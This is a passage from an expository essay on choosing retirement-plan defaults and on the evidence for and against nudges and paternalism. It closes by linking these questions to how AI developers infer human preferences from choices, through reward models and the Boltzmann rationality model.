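Suppose a company has ten workers, of whom six want to save 6 percent of their pay and four want to save nothing. A worker at the wrong rate loses $1,500. Everyone behaves as if opting out cost $2,000, so nobody leaves the default, whatever it is.

- With a default of 6 percent, four people are at the wrong rate, and they lose $6,000 in total.
- With a default of 0 percent, six people are at the wrong rate, and they lose $9,000.
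- If the company requires everyone to choose, all ten get the rate they want, but each bears the real part of the $2,000.

If π is the share of the opt-out cost that is real, requiring everyone to choose costs 10 × $2,000 × π, or $20,000π. This is less than $6,000 when π is below 30 percent. If the whole cost is real, the requirement costs $20,000 and is the worst of the three policies.

The employer can't learn π by watching the workers, because they stay at the default whatever π is. Their behavior shows only that the as-if cost is over $1,500.

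Compulsory choice helps only because inertia keeps people at rates they don't want. If the as-if cost were $1,000, everyone at the wrong rate would opt out. A 6 percent default would then cost $4,000π, because only four people would opt out, while compulsory choice would cost $10,000π, because all ten would have to choose.

### Requiring people to choose

Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied new hires who had to decide explicitly whether to enroll in a 401(k). This requirement raised initial enrollment by 28 percentage points compared with standard enrollment, in which employees are enrolled only if they sign up. Three months after hiring, the distribution of savings rates matched what standard enrollment would have taken thirty months to produce.

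Many people who fail to enroll at first seem to be putting it off or not thinking about it, since they eventually enroll without being required to. A default of zero therefore does not match what they want, at least during the months before they enroll. Their later enrollment doesn't show how burdensome they find the decision, which determines whether compulsion is worthwhile.

Carroll and colleagues also modeled the employer's decision, assuming that workers procrastinate because of present bias and judging their welfare by the long-run criterion, which ignores that bias. They found that compulsory choice is best when people have a strong tendency to procrastinate and want very different savings rates, because no single default suits many of them and few would switch from a default that doesn't suit them. When people procrastinate less, a default does better. It should be near the middle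 if people want similar rates, but toward one end if their preferences are widely spread. Financial illiteracy also favors automatic enrollment, since people who don't understand their options may choose badly when forced to.

### Estimating the as-if cost

Bernheim and colleagues estimated the as-if cost using records from a chemical company, an insurer and a food company that had changed their default contribution rates. All three matched employee contributions up to 6 percent of pay.

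Many employees contributed exactly 6 percent, the rate at which the employer match ends. The size of this cluster shows how strongly the match affects saving, which the researchers used to infer how much employees value their contributions. The cluster at the default rate shows how much of that value employees give up to avoid opting out. Because opt-out costs also affect the cluster at 6 percent, the researchers had to estimate both quantities together.

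Assuming that effort is the only reason employees stay with the default, Bernheim and colleagues estimated that 40 percent behave as if opting out were free. For an employee earning $40,000, the rest behave as if opting out cost more than $3,200 on average, with a median of more than $2,200. The researchers find it hard to believe that a typical employee would turn down even $100 to avoid making the choice.

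They then assumed that the real cost of opting out is 1 percent of the as-if cost, or about $25 to $30 for a typical person, and calculated what each of the other explanations would require. If people foresee their procrastination, β has to be 0.01, far below the usual estimates. If they don't, and β is a more ordinary 0.75, κ has to be 0.997. An employee would then remain almost certain that he was about to change his contribution rate, even after months of not doing so. The researchers doubt both explanations. Inattention requires only a high threshold χ, but the evidence that attention matters is mixed. A survey that drew unenrolled workers' attention to their 401(k) did not increase enrollment, although reminders affected saving in a related setting.

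The anchoring model also includes an opt-out cost, which the researchers could estimate separately because anchoring and opt-out costs produce different patterns around the default. If opting out is costly, people who want to contribute 5 or 7 percent don't bother to leave a default of 6, so few people contribute at the rates just above and below it. Anchoring pulls everyone toward the default and leaves no such gap. When the researchers allowed for both, the estimated average opt-out cost fell to $54, and the model fitted the data slightly better. They consider anchoring the most plausible explanation. This conclusion assumes that the default shifts everyone's taste for saving by the same amount, unless a smaller shift is enough to bring them to the default.

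### The case for the highest matched rate

Bernheim and colleagues measured the welfare effect of each default against an ideal in which every worker gets his preferred contribution rate without effort. In the models without anchoring, the best default for workers at all three companies was 6 percent, the highest rate the employer matched. The table gives the average losses from other defaults, as a percentage of pay, for employees who foresee their procrastination. It gives a range where the loss depends on whether their welfare is judged by the choices they make in advance or by those they make on the spot.

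| | Chemicals | Insurance | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's match | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Best default with the match | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Loss from a default of zero instead | 0.99–2.29% | 0.32–0.61% | 0.54–0.98% |
| Loss from the highest default instead | 0.42–0.57% | 0.67–1.17% | 0.58–0.93% |
| Best default without a match | 12–13% | 0–1% | 4–5% |
| Loss from a default of zero, without a match | 0.49–1.00% | 0–0.01% | 0.01–0.17% |

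At the chemical company, a default of zero costs an employee earning $40,000 about $400 on average by one standard and about $900 by the other. These losses are large compared with the value of the plan, which the researchers estimate at roughly 2 to 7 percent of pay. Without an employer match, the stakes are mostly much smaller, because an employee who does nothing isn't passing up the employer's money.

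The best default is the same in both frames, although one counts the whole as-if cost of opting out and the other counts only 1 percent of it. The choice of frame usually changes the size of the loss by less than half a percent of pay. This difference is small, even though the as-if cost averages thousands of dollars, because the people with the highest costs mostly stay at the default and never bear them, while most of those who opt out have low costs or none.

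A default of 6 percent does well because so many people want to contribute exactly that rate when their employer matches contributions up to it, and the default gives them that rate without any effort. In simulations with other matching limits, the best default was still the highest matched rate when the limit was intermediate, but often not when it was very low or very high.

Defaults beyond the legal limit on contributions can do even better for these employees by the long-run criterion. A default above 90 percent of pay would force nearly everyone to choose, as would a penalty of about 55 percent of pay for not choosing. But if even a small share of employees never chose, whatever the penalty, the best policy would switch abruptly to an attractive default with no penalty. A moderate penalty is worse than either policy because it punishes many people without making them choose.

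Employers could also let people decide in advance whether to opt out. This nearly eliminates the losses for people who would otherwise keep expecting to opt out tomorrow, whichever frame the analyst uses. But it makes the welfare judgment much less certain for those who foresee their procrastination. Nearly everyone would commit to opting out, including people who would find it very burdensome when the time came. Estimates of the loss then differ by as much as 4 percent of pay, depending on whether the analyst counts that burden.

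### The case for zero

If anchoring explains the default effect, the best policy is much harder to determine. Someone with no opt-out cost favors whichever default he faces, whether it is 3 percent or 10 percent. If every choice is in the welfare-relevant domain, P* therefore cannot rank any default above another.

If the chemical company had no match and raised its default from 0 to 15 percent, workers would on average lose 2.35 percent of pay as judged in the frame that goes with a default of zero, but gain 2.89 percent as judged in the frame that goes with the highest default.

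Madrian and Shea thought some employees saw the default as advice. If an analyst showed that employees wrongly take it as useful information, that would be a characterization failure, and she could narrow the domain of choices used to judge their welfare. She might then rely on choices that employees make in a neutral frame, for example when they have to pick a contribution rate before starting work.

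Bernheim and colleagues modeled such a frame by removing the anchor and found that the default then makes little difference to workers as a group. With the employer match, a 6 percent default is still best for them, but a default of zero costs them only 0.39, 0.15 and 0.22 percent of pay at the three companies. A higher default increases what employers pay in matching contributions and what the government loses in taxes. Because workers gain so little from it, the researchers conclude that the best default for society is zero.

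They could not measure the present value of these costs, so they did not compare them with the workers' gain, about $60 to $160 for someone earning $40,000. The conclusion also depends on their model of the neutral frame. They acknowledge that nobody yet understands anchoring well enough to be sure that removing it from the equation shows what people would want without an anchor.

Their other argument for a default of zero applies to all five explanations under some technical assumptions. If an employer wants to introduce a plan that leaves nobody worse off than having no plan, the default must be zero. Any higher default hurts a worker who wants to save nothing, because he must either save or go to the trouble of opting out. But this requirement rules out the 6 percent default in the ten-worker example, even though that default costs workers $3,000 less in total than a default of zero.

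### How much of the cost is real

*Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (Goldin and Reck 2022) studies a much wider class of models, in which a person chooses as if opting out reduced her welfare by γ, when it actually reduces it by only πγ. Economists can infer γ from her choices, but not π. The paper shows that the best policy is either to minimize opt-outs or to get people to choose for themselves, depending on π.

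In the 2020 manuscript of the article, Goldin and Reck apply this to a company's 401(k) plan. They find that compulsory choice is best if less than 8 percent of the as-if cost is real, or about $160 for the median employee. If a larger share is real, the best default is the one that the fewest people leave, which at this company is the contribution rate that earns the full employer match. In an earlier draft (Goldin and Reck 2017), they put the threshold at 6 to 9 percent, or $120 to $180.

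These results are closer to those of Bernheim and colleagues than they may seem. Bernheim and colleagues assumed that only 1 percent of the as-if cost is real, well below the threshold. By the long-run criterion, they also found that forcing people to choose would be best. They recommend a 6 percent default because they consider only legal defaults, none of which is extreme enough to make everyone choose. An employer that can require a decision does not need an extreme default.

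Compulsory choice looks attractive if the only real cost is filling in a form, since few people would charge $160 to do that. But people may also have to work out how much to save, which could be a substantial part of the real cost. In 2017, Goldin and Reck considered evidence on the real cost and thought it was probably low enough to favor compulsory choice. They added that uncertainty about the real cost favors a default, because the cost of compulsory choice depends much more heavily on π than the cost of a default does.

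In the ten-worker example, an employer who thinks that π is equally likely to be 5 percent or 95 percent expects compulsory choice to cost $10,000, compared with $6,000 for the 6 percent default. Minimax regret also favors the default, because compulsory choice could be $13,000 worse than the default, while the default could be at most $5,000 worse.

The calculation also assumes that people choose well when required to. Suppose two of the six workers who want to save 6 percent misunderstand compound interest and would choose to save nothing. Their mistakes would add $3,000 to the $20,000π cost of compulsory choice, which would then be best only if π were below 15 percent. Similarly, Goldin and Reck find that if employees save too little for reasons unrelated to the default, the best policy shifts away from compulsory choice and toward a fairly high default.

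### When to minimize opt-outs

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2003 that employers pick the default that the fewest people opt out of. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell (2020), in *Optimal Default Options*, work out when this rule is approximately right. They study what happens as opt-out costs become small, and use simulations to check that the results are a decent guide when costs are larger.

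Suppose the as-if cost is $300, so people stay at the default if they lose less than $300 by staying. Suppose also that their preferred rates are spread evenly around the default, and that the loss grows with the square of the distance from it. Among people who stay, the loss ranges from nothing for those who prefer the default rate to almost $300 for those whose preferred rates are furthest from it. The average is a third of the maximum, or $100. Staying is therefore better for this group on average only if the real cost of opting out is more than $100.

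Let β now be the real cost divided by the as-if cost, and let η be a person's real cost relative to the average. The value of keeping that person at the default is then proportional to

η(1 − 1/(3β)).

This is positive if β is above one third, so the employer should try to keep people at the default, giving more weight to those with higher costs. If β is below one third for everyone, it is negative, and the employer should try to get people to leave the default.

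Counting opt-outs works if people's costs and biases are unrelated to what they want, but it can fail badly otherwise. Suppose, in a variant of the ten-worker example, that the real cost of opting out is $10 for each of the six workers who want to save 6 percent and $500 for each of the four who want to save nothing, and that everyone whose default is not the rate they want opts out. With a 6 percent default, four people opt out at a total cost of $2,000, while with a default of zero, six opt out at a total cost of $60. An employer minimizing opt-outs would choose the 6 percent default.

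Such cases may not be typical. Bernheim and colleagues studied three companies. With the employer match removed, the default that minimized opt-outs was often not the best one, but using it cost workers at most 0.17 percent of pay.

The one-third threshold disappears if many people want exactly the same contribution rate, as many do with the highest rate their employer will match. Those people lose nothing if that rate is the default, so when opt-out costs are small, the employer should try to keep people at the default even if almost none of the as-if cost is real. This may help explain why Goldin and Reck's estimated threshold is 8 percent rather than closer to 33 percent.

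### What happens after several years

Employees can change their contributions later, so early enrollment figures may exaggerate the lasting effect of a default. In the passage Econlib quotes, Madrian and Shea mention simulations in which inertia from automatic enrollment might reduce total 401(k) savings after only a few years. For example, if nine in ten workers stay at a 3 percent default, the average contribution is 2.7 percent of pay. If six in ten eventually sign up on their own at 6 percent without automatic enrollment, the average is 3.6 percent.

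Taha Choukhmane's research suggests that savers who start without automatic enrollment tend to catch up with those who were enrolled automatically. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell cite it as evidence that the effects of defaults may be temporary for many workers. *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), by James Choi and colleagues, examined nine 401(k) plans and accounted for workers changing jobs and often withdrawing their savings when they leave. It estimated that automatic enrollment raises saving by only 0.6 percent of income in the long run.

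Some of the extra saving may also come from borrowing. John Beshears and colleagues, in *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?* (2024), studied small employers in Britain. For each additional month of enrollment, an employee's pension savings grew by £32 to £38 on average, and unsecured debt grew by about £7.

These findings weaken the case for using a high default to help people who save too little, because contributions overstate how much the default adds to their wealth. They also reduce what an employer can gain by making people choose. In the ten-worker example, compulsory choice beats the 6 percent default if its real cost is below $600 per person. If everyone at the wrong rate corrected it sooner and each lost $500 instead of $1,500, that limit would fall to $200.

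The best default could also change if one group corrects its contribution rate faster than the other. Suppose the six workers who want to save catch up quickly under a default of zero and lose only $500 each, while the four who don't want to save still lose $1,500 each under the 6 percent default. The default of zero then costs $3,000 and the 6 percent default still costs $6,000. To choose between them, an employer needs to know how quickly the unwilling savers drop out, and how much they lose in interest if they borrow instead or in tax penalties if they withdraw the money.

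## Paternalism when it is uncertain which choices reflect welfare

An employer who sets a default contribution rate has to act before anyone has settled which choices reflect the workers' welfare. The same is true of a cafeteria director arranging a counter, a doctor describing an operation, and an AI system listing options for its user. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call their advice for all of them libertarian paternalism.

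Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, call a policy paternalistic if it is meant to influence people's choices in a way that makes them better off. It is also libertarian if people remain free to choose something else. The usual tool is a nudge, a change in the frame that steers people without forbidding any option or changing their incentives much.

### Someone has to choose a frame

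Thaler and Sunstein describe a cafeteria director who could arrange the food in the way she thinks best for her customers, arrange it at random, or try to make them as fat as possible. They doubt that anyone would recommend the last two. They conclude in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) that a form of paternalism is unavoidable in such circumstances.

The director cannot avoid influencing what people eat, but her influence need not be paternalistic. She could put whatever is easiest to refill at the front, which would not be paternalistic by Thaler and Sunstein's own definition. They could reply that she has no good reason to ignore her customers' interests when she could just as easily serve them. That is a fair reply if she knows what their interests are. But Joe takes whichever of the cake and the fruit is at the front, so his choices alone don't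 show which is better for him. Having to put something at the front doesn't give her a reason to choose the fruit over the cake.

Thaler and Sunstein see the difficulty. If what people choose depends on the starting point, a planner can't pick the starting point by asking what people choose. They would compare costs and benefits directly where possible, and otherwise use one of three substitutes:

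- Pick the arrangement that most people would choose if they had to make an explicit choice.
- Require everyone to choose.
- Pick the arrangement that the fewest people opt out of.

Thaler and Sunstein admit that the majority's choice may depend on the starting point, which would make the reasoning circular. Counting opt-outs has a similar problem. In the example of the ten workers, nobody opts out of either default, so the count is zero under both. Requiring a choice avoids this circularity, but they point out that many employees would rather not have to choose, so the requirement overrides a preference too.

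The majority's choice is a better guide to welfare when most people choose the same option whatever the default. In the retirement plan that Madrian and Shea studied, the majority's choice depended on the default, since just under half of employees participated when they had to sign up. Thaler and Sunstein still favor automatic enrollment, partly because most employees eventually join such plans anyway and partly because they think saving too little usually does more harm than saving too much. The second reason is a judgment about welfare that is not based on employees' choices.

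### Better off, as judged by themselves

In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein say they aim to make choosers "better off, as judged by themselves". In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, Robert Sugden accuses them of switching between two meanings of the phrase. The first applies to people who admit to a lack of self-control and want help, but he thinks this covers few of the cases they discuss. The second is based on what people would want if they made no errors. This covers many more cases, but the planner then has to decide what people would want.

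Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replies that he and Thaler never meant to deny being paternalists, and that the standard is there to limit what a paternalist may do. He compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which has better information about the route than the driver does but lets the driver pick the destination. In one of his examples, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medication, but he forgets. His doctor texts him reminders, and he is glad to get them. Sugden agrees that the standard works here, because Luke wants the same thing in every frame.

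Sunstein and Sugden also agree about Ted, a smoker who wishes he could quit and is glad when gruesome pictures on the packet finally make him do it. They disagree about how common such people are. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70 percent said they did. Sugden objects that the question counted even the smallest problem and opened with the words "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. He would rather count how many people restrain themselves when they get the chance. A British betting firm with 2.7 million online users gave them a button to lock their own accounts, and they locked about 3,000 a week. Even if every lock was by a different person, only about 6 percent of users locked their accounts in a year. But many of the others may gamble very little, and some who need the button may lack the self-control to press it.

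Thaler and Benartzi's Save More Tomorrow plan lets employees commit in advance to increasing their retirement contributions with each pay raise, and they can leave at any time. At the first company to try it, those who joined went from saving 3.5 percent of their pay to 11.6 percent in a little over two years, and very few dropped out. Joining is good evidence that they wanted to save more when they signed up, but staying is weaker evidence, because the inertia that keeps people at a default would also keep them in the plan.

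The standard has most trouble when the nudge creates the preference. Sunstein imagines that Mary's employer automatically enrolls her in a cheap health plan with limited coverage, and she prefers it. If the employer instead enrolls her in an expensive plan with wide coverage, she prefers that one. In another example, Thomas is unsure whether to have a risky operation. If his doctor stresses what he could lose without it, he agrees, and if his doctor stresses what he could lose by having it, he refuses. Sunstein concedes that the standard doesn't determine what the employer or the doctor should do, and that they need to inquire more directly into welfare.

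He maintains that the standard still rules out some nudges. When Gretchen's employer moves the salads to the front of the cafeteria, she starts eating them and likes them. If she disliked them, the nudge would fail the test. Sugden answers that her judgment after the nudge may depend on the frame too. Suppose Thomas has agreed to the operation, and shortly before it he reads a website that stresses the dangers. He may now wish he had refused. The doctor can't use Thomas's judgment to choose a frame, because that judgment changes with the frame.

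Sugden is right about Thomas, but part of Sunstein's reply still holds. If Gretchen would think herself worse off with the salads however anyone presented them, her employer can reject the nudge without deciding which frame to trust. P* follows the same reasoning, and it also leaves Thomas's two options unranked.

Sunstein (2020) proposes that regulators should presume people are the best judges of their own good, but only so far as they are adequately informed and sufficiently free of bias. Strong evidence about welfare can override the presumption. Bernheim would defer to people's direct judgments, which concern ends. Sunstein replies that how much this protects people's choices depends on how broadly the analyst describes their ends. Norma's end might be an apple, a good snack or a good life. If it is a good life, almost everything she chooses is a means to it, so a regulator could respect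 her end and still overrule nearly all her choices.

Sunstein also thinks that some choices of ends are bad on any plausible account of welfare, as when someone risks an early death for very little in return. A regulator who accepts this can sometimes act where P* does not rank the options. But the regulator then needs a view of what makes a life good, and Sunstein advises great caution about this, because reasonable people weigh health, excitement and devotion to a cause differently.

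### Helping people who err at little cost to others

Someone who distrusts planners might still accept a policy if it does little damage when people were choosing well all along. Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, call a regulation asymmetrically paternalistic if it greatly benefits people who make errors and does little or no harm to people who are fully rational. They would adopt such a regulation if

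pB − (1 − p)C − I + Δπ > 0.

Here p is the share of consumers who err, B is the average benefit to each of them, and C is the average cost to each of the others. I is the cost of running the policy, and Δπ is the change in firms' profits. In the example below, I and Δπ are both measured per consumer.

One application is a cooling-off period, which lets a customer cancel a purchase within a few days. Suppose 10 percent of the people who buy from a door-to-door salesman do so in the heat of the moment, and each gains $200 by canceling. The rest lose $2 each because they wait longer for delivery. The paperwork costs $5 per sale, and the firm loses $80 of profit on each canceled sale, or $8 per sale on average. The total is

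0.10 × 200 − 0.90 × 2 − 5 − 8 = $5.20 per sale,

so the policy is worthwhile. With the other figures unchanged, it remains worthwhile as long as more than about 5.7 percent of buyers err.

The calculation assumes that the buyers who cancel were wrong to buy. If the salesman misled them about the product and they cancel when they find out, Bernheim's test supports this assumption. But suppose a man understands what he is buying, signs because he is excited, and cancels three days later because he has become timid. His choices conflict, and neither involves a misunderstanding. If the excited choice is the better guide to his welfare, canceling hurts him and B is negative. With B at −$200, the same policy loses $34.80 per sale.

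The requirement that C be small therefore protects people who would make the same choice in either state of mind, whether to buy or not, but it does not protect people whose choice the policy reverses. For them, the planner still has to know which of the two choices was the error.

### What a planner has to know about a nudge

In *Informational Requirements of Nudging* (2018), Jean-Michel Benkert and Nick Netzer examine whether a planner could learn this from choices. Like Rubinstein and Salant's analyst, she knows how each frame distorts a person's choices, and she keeps every ranking that could be his true one given what he chooses. She can recommend one frame over another only if, under every ranking she has kept, he would do at least as well in it from every menu.

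Whether the director can do this depends on how Joe decides. If placing a dish at the front of the counter merely makes it seem more attractive to him, she can recommend putting both dishes at the back, where he will take the one he prefers. She only needs to know how placement affects his choice, not whether he prefers cake or fruit.

Suppose instead that Joe looks along the counter and takes the first dish that is good enough, and that his standard never changes. If only one of cake and fruit is good enough, he takes it wherever it is, and if neither is, he looks at both and takes the better one. The order therefore matters only when both are good enough, because he then takes whichever he sees first. The best display would put his favorite first, but his choices can't reveal which dish that is, because he would behave the same way whichever he preferred. The director could understand Joe's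 decision process perfectly and watch him for years without learning which dish to put first.

She also has to be right about how he chooses. If she wrongly believes that being in the front row makes a dish more appealing to him, she may put both dishes at the back and treat his choice there as his true preference, when he merely took the one he saw first.

### When a nudge works and welfare falls

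In *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, Hunt Allcott, Daniel Cohen, William Morrison and Dmitry Taubinsky argue that a nudge's effect on welfare depends partly on whether it changes the behavior of the people who were making mistakes. Researchers usually count a nudge as a success if it moves average behavior in the intended direction, but the paper argues that this is a poor guide to its effect on welfare.

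Suppose a sugary drink costs $5, both to make and to buy. It has two groups of 100 potential customers, and in each group the drink's true value is spread evenly between $0 and $10. The careless group ignores the effect on health and overvalues the drink by $2, while the careful group values it correctly. The government can add a warning label or a $1 tax. The label has no effect on the careless group but frightens the careful group into undervaluing the drink by $2.

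| | Careless buyers | Careful buyers | Total sales | Total loss from mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 70 | 50 | 120 | $20 |
| Warning label | 70 | 30 | 100 | $40 |
| $1 tax | 60 | 40 | 100 | $10 |
| Everyone values the drink correctly, no tax | 50 | 50 | 100 | $0 |

With no policy, 20 careless people buy a drink that is worth between $3 and $5 to them, and they lose $1 each on average. The label doubles the total loss, because the careless people keep making the same mistake and 20 careful people now give up a drink that was worth between $5 and $7 to them. Researchers who measured only sales would judge the label a complete success, because sales fall to exactly the number that well-informed people would buy.

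The tax reduces sales by the same amount and halves the loss, if the government returns the revenue. The careless group still buys slightly too much and the careful group now buys slightly too little, but these two small errors do less harm than one large one because the loss grows with the square of the error. A label that made everybody value the drink $1 less would have the same effect on purchases as the tax. So if the tax is already set at the best level, a label helps only if it reduces the differences between people's errors, for instance by persuading the careless group to buy less. Allcott and colleagues prove more generally that the average effect of a nudge is irrelevant once taxes are optimal.

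They also applied their method to randomized experiments with fuel economy labels on cars and health labels on sugary drinks. Both types of label moved people's choices in the intended direction on average, but according to the researchers' model, they may also have lowered welfare because they made the errors more varied. That conclusion depends on the researchers' estimates of how biased different participants were, so an analyst who judged bias differently could reach a different conclusion from the same purchases.

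### Mandates and free choice

A planner who finds nudges too weak could require everyone to take the same option. The philosopher Sarah Conly and the lawyers Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes have defended such coercion. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, concedes that supporters of nudging might accept mandates and bans if the evidence of harm is very strong.

Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, ask how much evidence a planner would need to justify paternalism. They assume that everyone has a stable preference but sometimes fails to act on it, which makes the planner's task easier than it would be under Bernheim's or Sugden's assumptions. If everyone also wanted the same thing and the planner knew what it was, she could require it. The task is hard because people want different things and make different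 errors.

Suppose that, out of 100 people, 70 would be $10 better off with option A and 30 would be $30 better off with option B. Requiring A costs the second group $900 in total, and requiring B costs the first group $700, so B is the better mandate. If people choose for themselves, 40 of them choose wrongly. If these are 28 of the 70 and 12 of the 30, the errors cost $640, and free choice is better than either mandate. If they are 20 of the 70 and 20 of the 30, the errors cost $800, and the planner should require B. The planner therefore has to know how likely people with each preference are to err, as well as what people want and how many err in total. The cost of free choice depends on the number of errors in each group multiplied by the loss from each error.

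Good data about each option would not fill the gap. Suppose trials show that treatment A cures 60 percent of patients and treatment B cures 50 percent. If patients choose for themselves, the share cured could be anywhere from 10 to 100 percent. At least 10 percent of patients must respond to both treatments, since the two figures add up to 110. If exactly 10 percent do, then everyone responds to at least one. In that case, good choosers would all be cured, while the worst possible choosers would be cured only if they responded to both. In general, if C is the sum of the two cure rates, the share cured under free choice lies between

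max(0, C − 1) and min(C, 1).

With cure rates of 95 and 90 percent, the range is much narrower, from 85 to 100 percent. But in both examples it extends above and below the cure rate when everyone has to take the better treatment. This is always true unless one of the treatments cures everybody or nobody. The trials therefore can't show whether a mandate would do better than free choice.

The best policy isn't obvious even when the planner knows that people have become more rational. Manski and Sheshinski study people who misjudge the value of each option by a random amount, and find cases in which the planner should offer fewer options as these errors shrink. They accuse behavioral economists of "incredible certitude" for claiming to have found optimal policies, and urge them to treat policy as a decision under uncertainty, made by a planner whose own rationality is limited.

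### Three ways to decide without knowing

Suppose a planner believes that choices in one of two frames, A or B, reveal people's welfare, but she doesn't know which. She can set default 1, set default 2, or require everyone to make an active choice. The table shows how much worse each policy is than the best one available, in dollars per person.

| Policy | Loss if frame A reveals welfare | Loss if frame B reveals welfare | Largest loss |
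|---|---|---|---|
| Default 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Default 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Active choice | 3 | 3 | 3 |

She could insist on unanimity, and reject a policy only if another is at least as good by both standards and better by one. Here she can't reject anything. If choosing took more effort, so that active choice lost 9 by either standard, she could rule it out, because default 1 would be better by both. But she would still have no way to choose between the two defaults.

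If she uses minimax regret instead, she looks for the smallest number in the last column and requires active choice. She doesn't have to say how likely it is that either frame reveals welfare.

If she is willing to give frame A a probability q, she can compare expected losses:

- Default 1: 8(1 − q)
- Default 2: 10q
- Active choice: 3

Default 1 is best if q is above 62.5 percent, default 2 is best if q is below 30 percent, and active choice is best in between. Two people who put q at 35 and 60 percent can therefore agree on active choice even though they disagree about welfare.

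It is less clear where the probability q should come from. Because the ambiguity is normative, the planner may already know what everyone does in both frames, and watching more choices won't help. If a comprehension test showed that people misunderstand their options in frame B, she would have a reason to raise q. When people understand the facts in both frames, as with present bias, q reflects her own opinion about which choices deserve respect.

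Minimax regret does not require her to state that opinion, but it has some odd consequences. Suppose active choice caused a loss of 6 by either standard. She would still require it, because its largest loss would be smaller than that of either default. Yet active choice would not minimize expected loss for any value of q, because default 1 would beat it whenever q was above 25 percent and default 2 would beat it whenever q was below 60 percent. She could also reduce the average loss to about 4.4, whichever frame reveals welfare, by randomly assigning five-ninths of people to default 1 and the rest to default 2.

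A planner's decision can also depend on a policy she would never adopt. Suppose the original table also included default 3, which is 6 better than default 1 if frame A reveals welfare and 20 worse than default 2 if frame B does. Under frame A, every other policy's loss relative to the best policy would rise by 6. The largest losses would then be 8 for default 1, 16 for default 2, 9 for active choice and 20 for default 3. A planner who was going to require active choice would now set default 1, although she has learned nothing new about the original three policies.

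Minimax regret and expected loss also both treat a dollar lost by one standard as equal to a dollar lost by the other. A planner who requires the standards to agree doesn't need this assumption, but she often can't decide because she never weighs a loss by one standard against a loss by the other.

### Whose tastes the planner follows

A planner who has to supply q herself might unknowingly give more credit to the frame in which people choose what she would choose. In 2021, Sandro Ambuehl, Bernheim and Axel Ockenfels called a tendency of this kind projective paternalism. According to Grossmann's *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), participants in their research who could restrict other people's options tended to push them toward what the participants themselves preferred, but usually left some room for choice.

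Grossmann represents such a planner as someone who judges an option z by

W(z) = φU(z) + (1 − φ)V(z),

where U is 1 if she likes z better than the alternative and 0 if she doesn't, V is the same for the person she is deciding for, and φ is the weight she gives to her own taste. John Stuart Mill's principles would require φ to be zero. Suppose she prefers x, and believes that 70 percent of people prefer y. Imposing x scores φ + 0.3(1 − φ), and imposing y scores 0.7(1 − φ). She will impose x on everyone if φ is above 2/7, or about 29 percent. A fairly modest weight on her own taste is enough to override a large majority.

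In Grossmann's experiments, one participant, the chooser, decided between a safe amount of money and a lottery whose odds he knew only in part. Another participant, the planner, knew the odds and could either let him choose or impose one of the options. Her pay didn't depend on what he got. Planners intervened over 60 percent less often when the chooser was fully informed. This fits the view that misunderstanding is the main reason to overrule someone, and suggests that many people without training in economics share it.

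Planners were less respectful when they decided what to impose. In a second, larger experiment, Grossmann told some planners which option the chooser would prefer. They used both this information and their own preference, and he couldn't rule out that the two mattered equally. Planners also favored the safe amount for reasons beyond their own taste. When planner and chooser both preferred the safe amount, the planner imposed it in 79.6 percent of cases. When both preferred the lottery, the planner imposed it in only 52.2 percent. Perhaps planners wanted to avoid an outcome that the chooser might regret.

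The stakes were small, and the planners were not officials, who must answer to voters and courts and may have more expertise. But the results are evidence against assuming that a planner who knows what someone else wants will set her own preference aside.

Most planners gave choosers information when they could. The few who withheld it were more likely to intervene, and about 3 percent of participants seemed to keep choosers ignorant to have an excuse for overruling them. Planners were also less likely to inform a chooser if they thought his mistakes would lead him to the option they preferred.

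## Separating preferences from biases in AI systems that learn from people

Developers of AI systems face the planner's problem on a large scale, because they train many of these systems on people's choices. A social media company ranks posts by predicting what each user will click on, reply to or keep watching. A chatbot developer shows raters two replies to the same prompt and asks which is better. The developer uses many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a program that scores replies, and then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher. Developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

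### The logistic choice model

To get from choices to preferences, developers usually assume that people choose better options more often, though not always. The most common version, as Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, is Boltzmann rationality. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's utility. For two options, this gives the logistic formula

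P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[U(x) − U(y)])).

When the rationality parameter β (unrelated to the beta of present bias) is zero, the person picks at random, and when it is large, she picks the better option almost every time. For any β above zero, she errs more often when the options are close in value.

Suppose Joe takes cake over fruit 90 percent of the time. Then

β[U(cake) − U(fruit)] = ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2.

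His choices determine only this product, so the difference in utility depends on what the developer assumes about β:

| Assumed β | Utility of cake minus utility of fruit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 22 |
| −1 | −2.2 |

In the last row, fruit is better for Joe and he tends to pick the worse option. All three rows predict the same choices, so watching him for longer would not show which row is correct.

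Cake is better in both of the first two rows, but by different amounts. This difference is often harmless because the units of utility are arbitrary. It matters if the developer has to weigh Joe's gain against somebody else's loss, or if Joe chooses more carefully in some situations than in others. The last row reverses the ranking. Developers exclude it by assuming that β is positive, which is sensible, but they did not learn this from Joe's choices.

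The formula also treats errors as random. Suppose Joe always takes whatever is at the front of the counter, and the cake is there nine days out of ten. A developer who doesn't record the display would conclude that he prefers cake by 2.2, and more data would make her more confident without correcting for the effect of the display.

### Why behavior fits any preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem goes far beyond β. They represent what a person wants by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation. A decision procedure p, which includes all her biases, turns R into her behavior π:

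p(R) = π.

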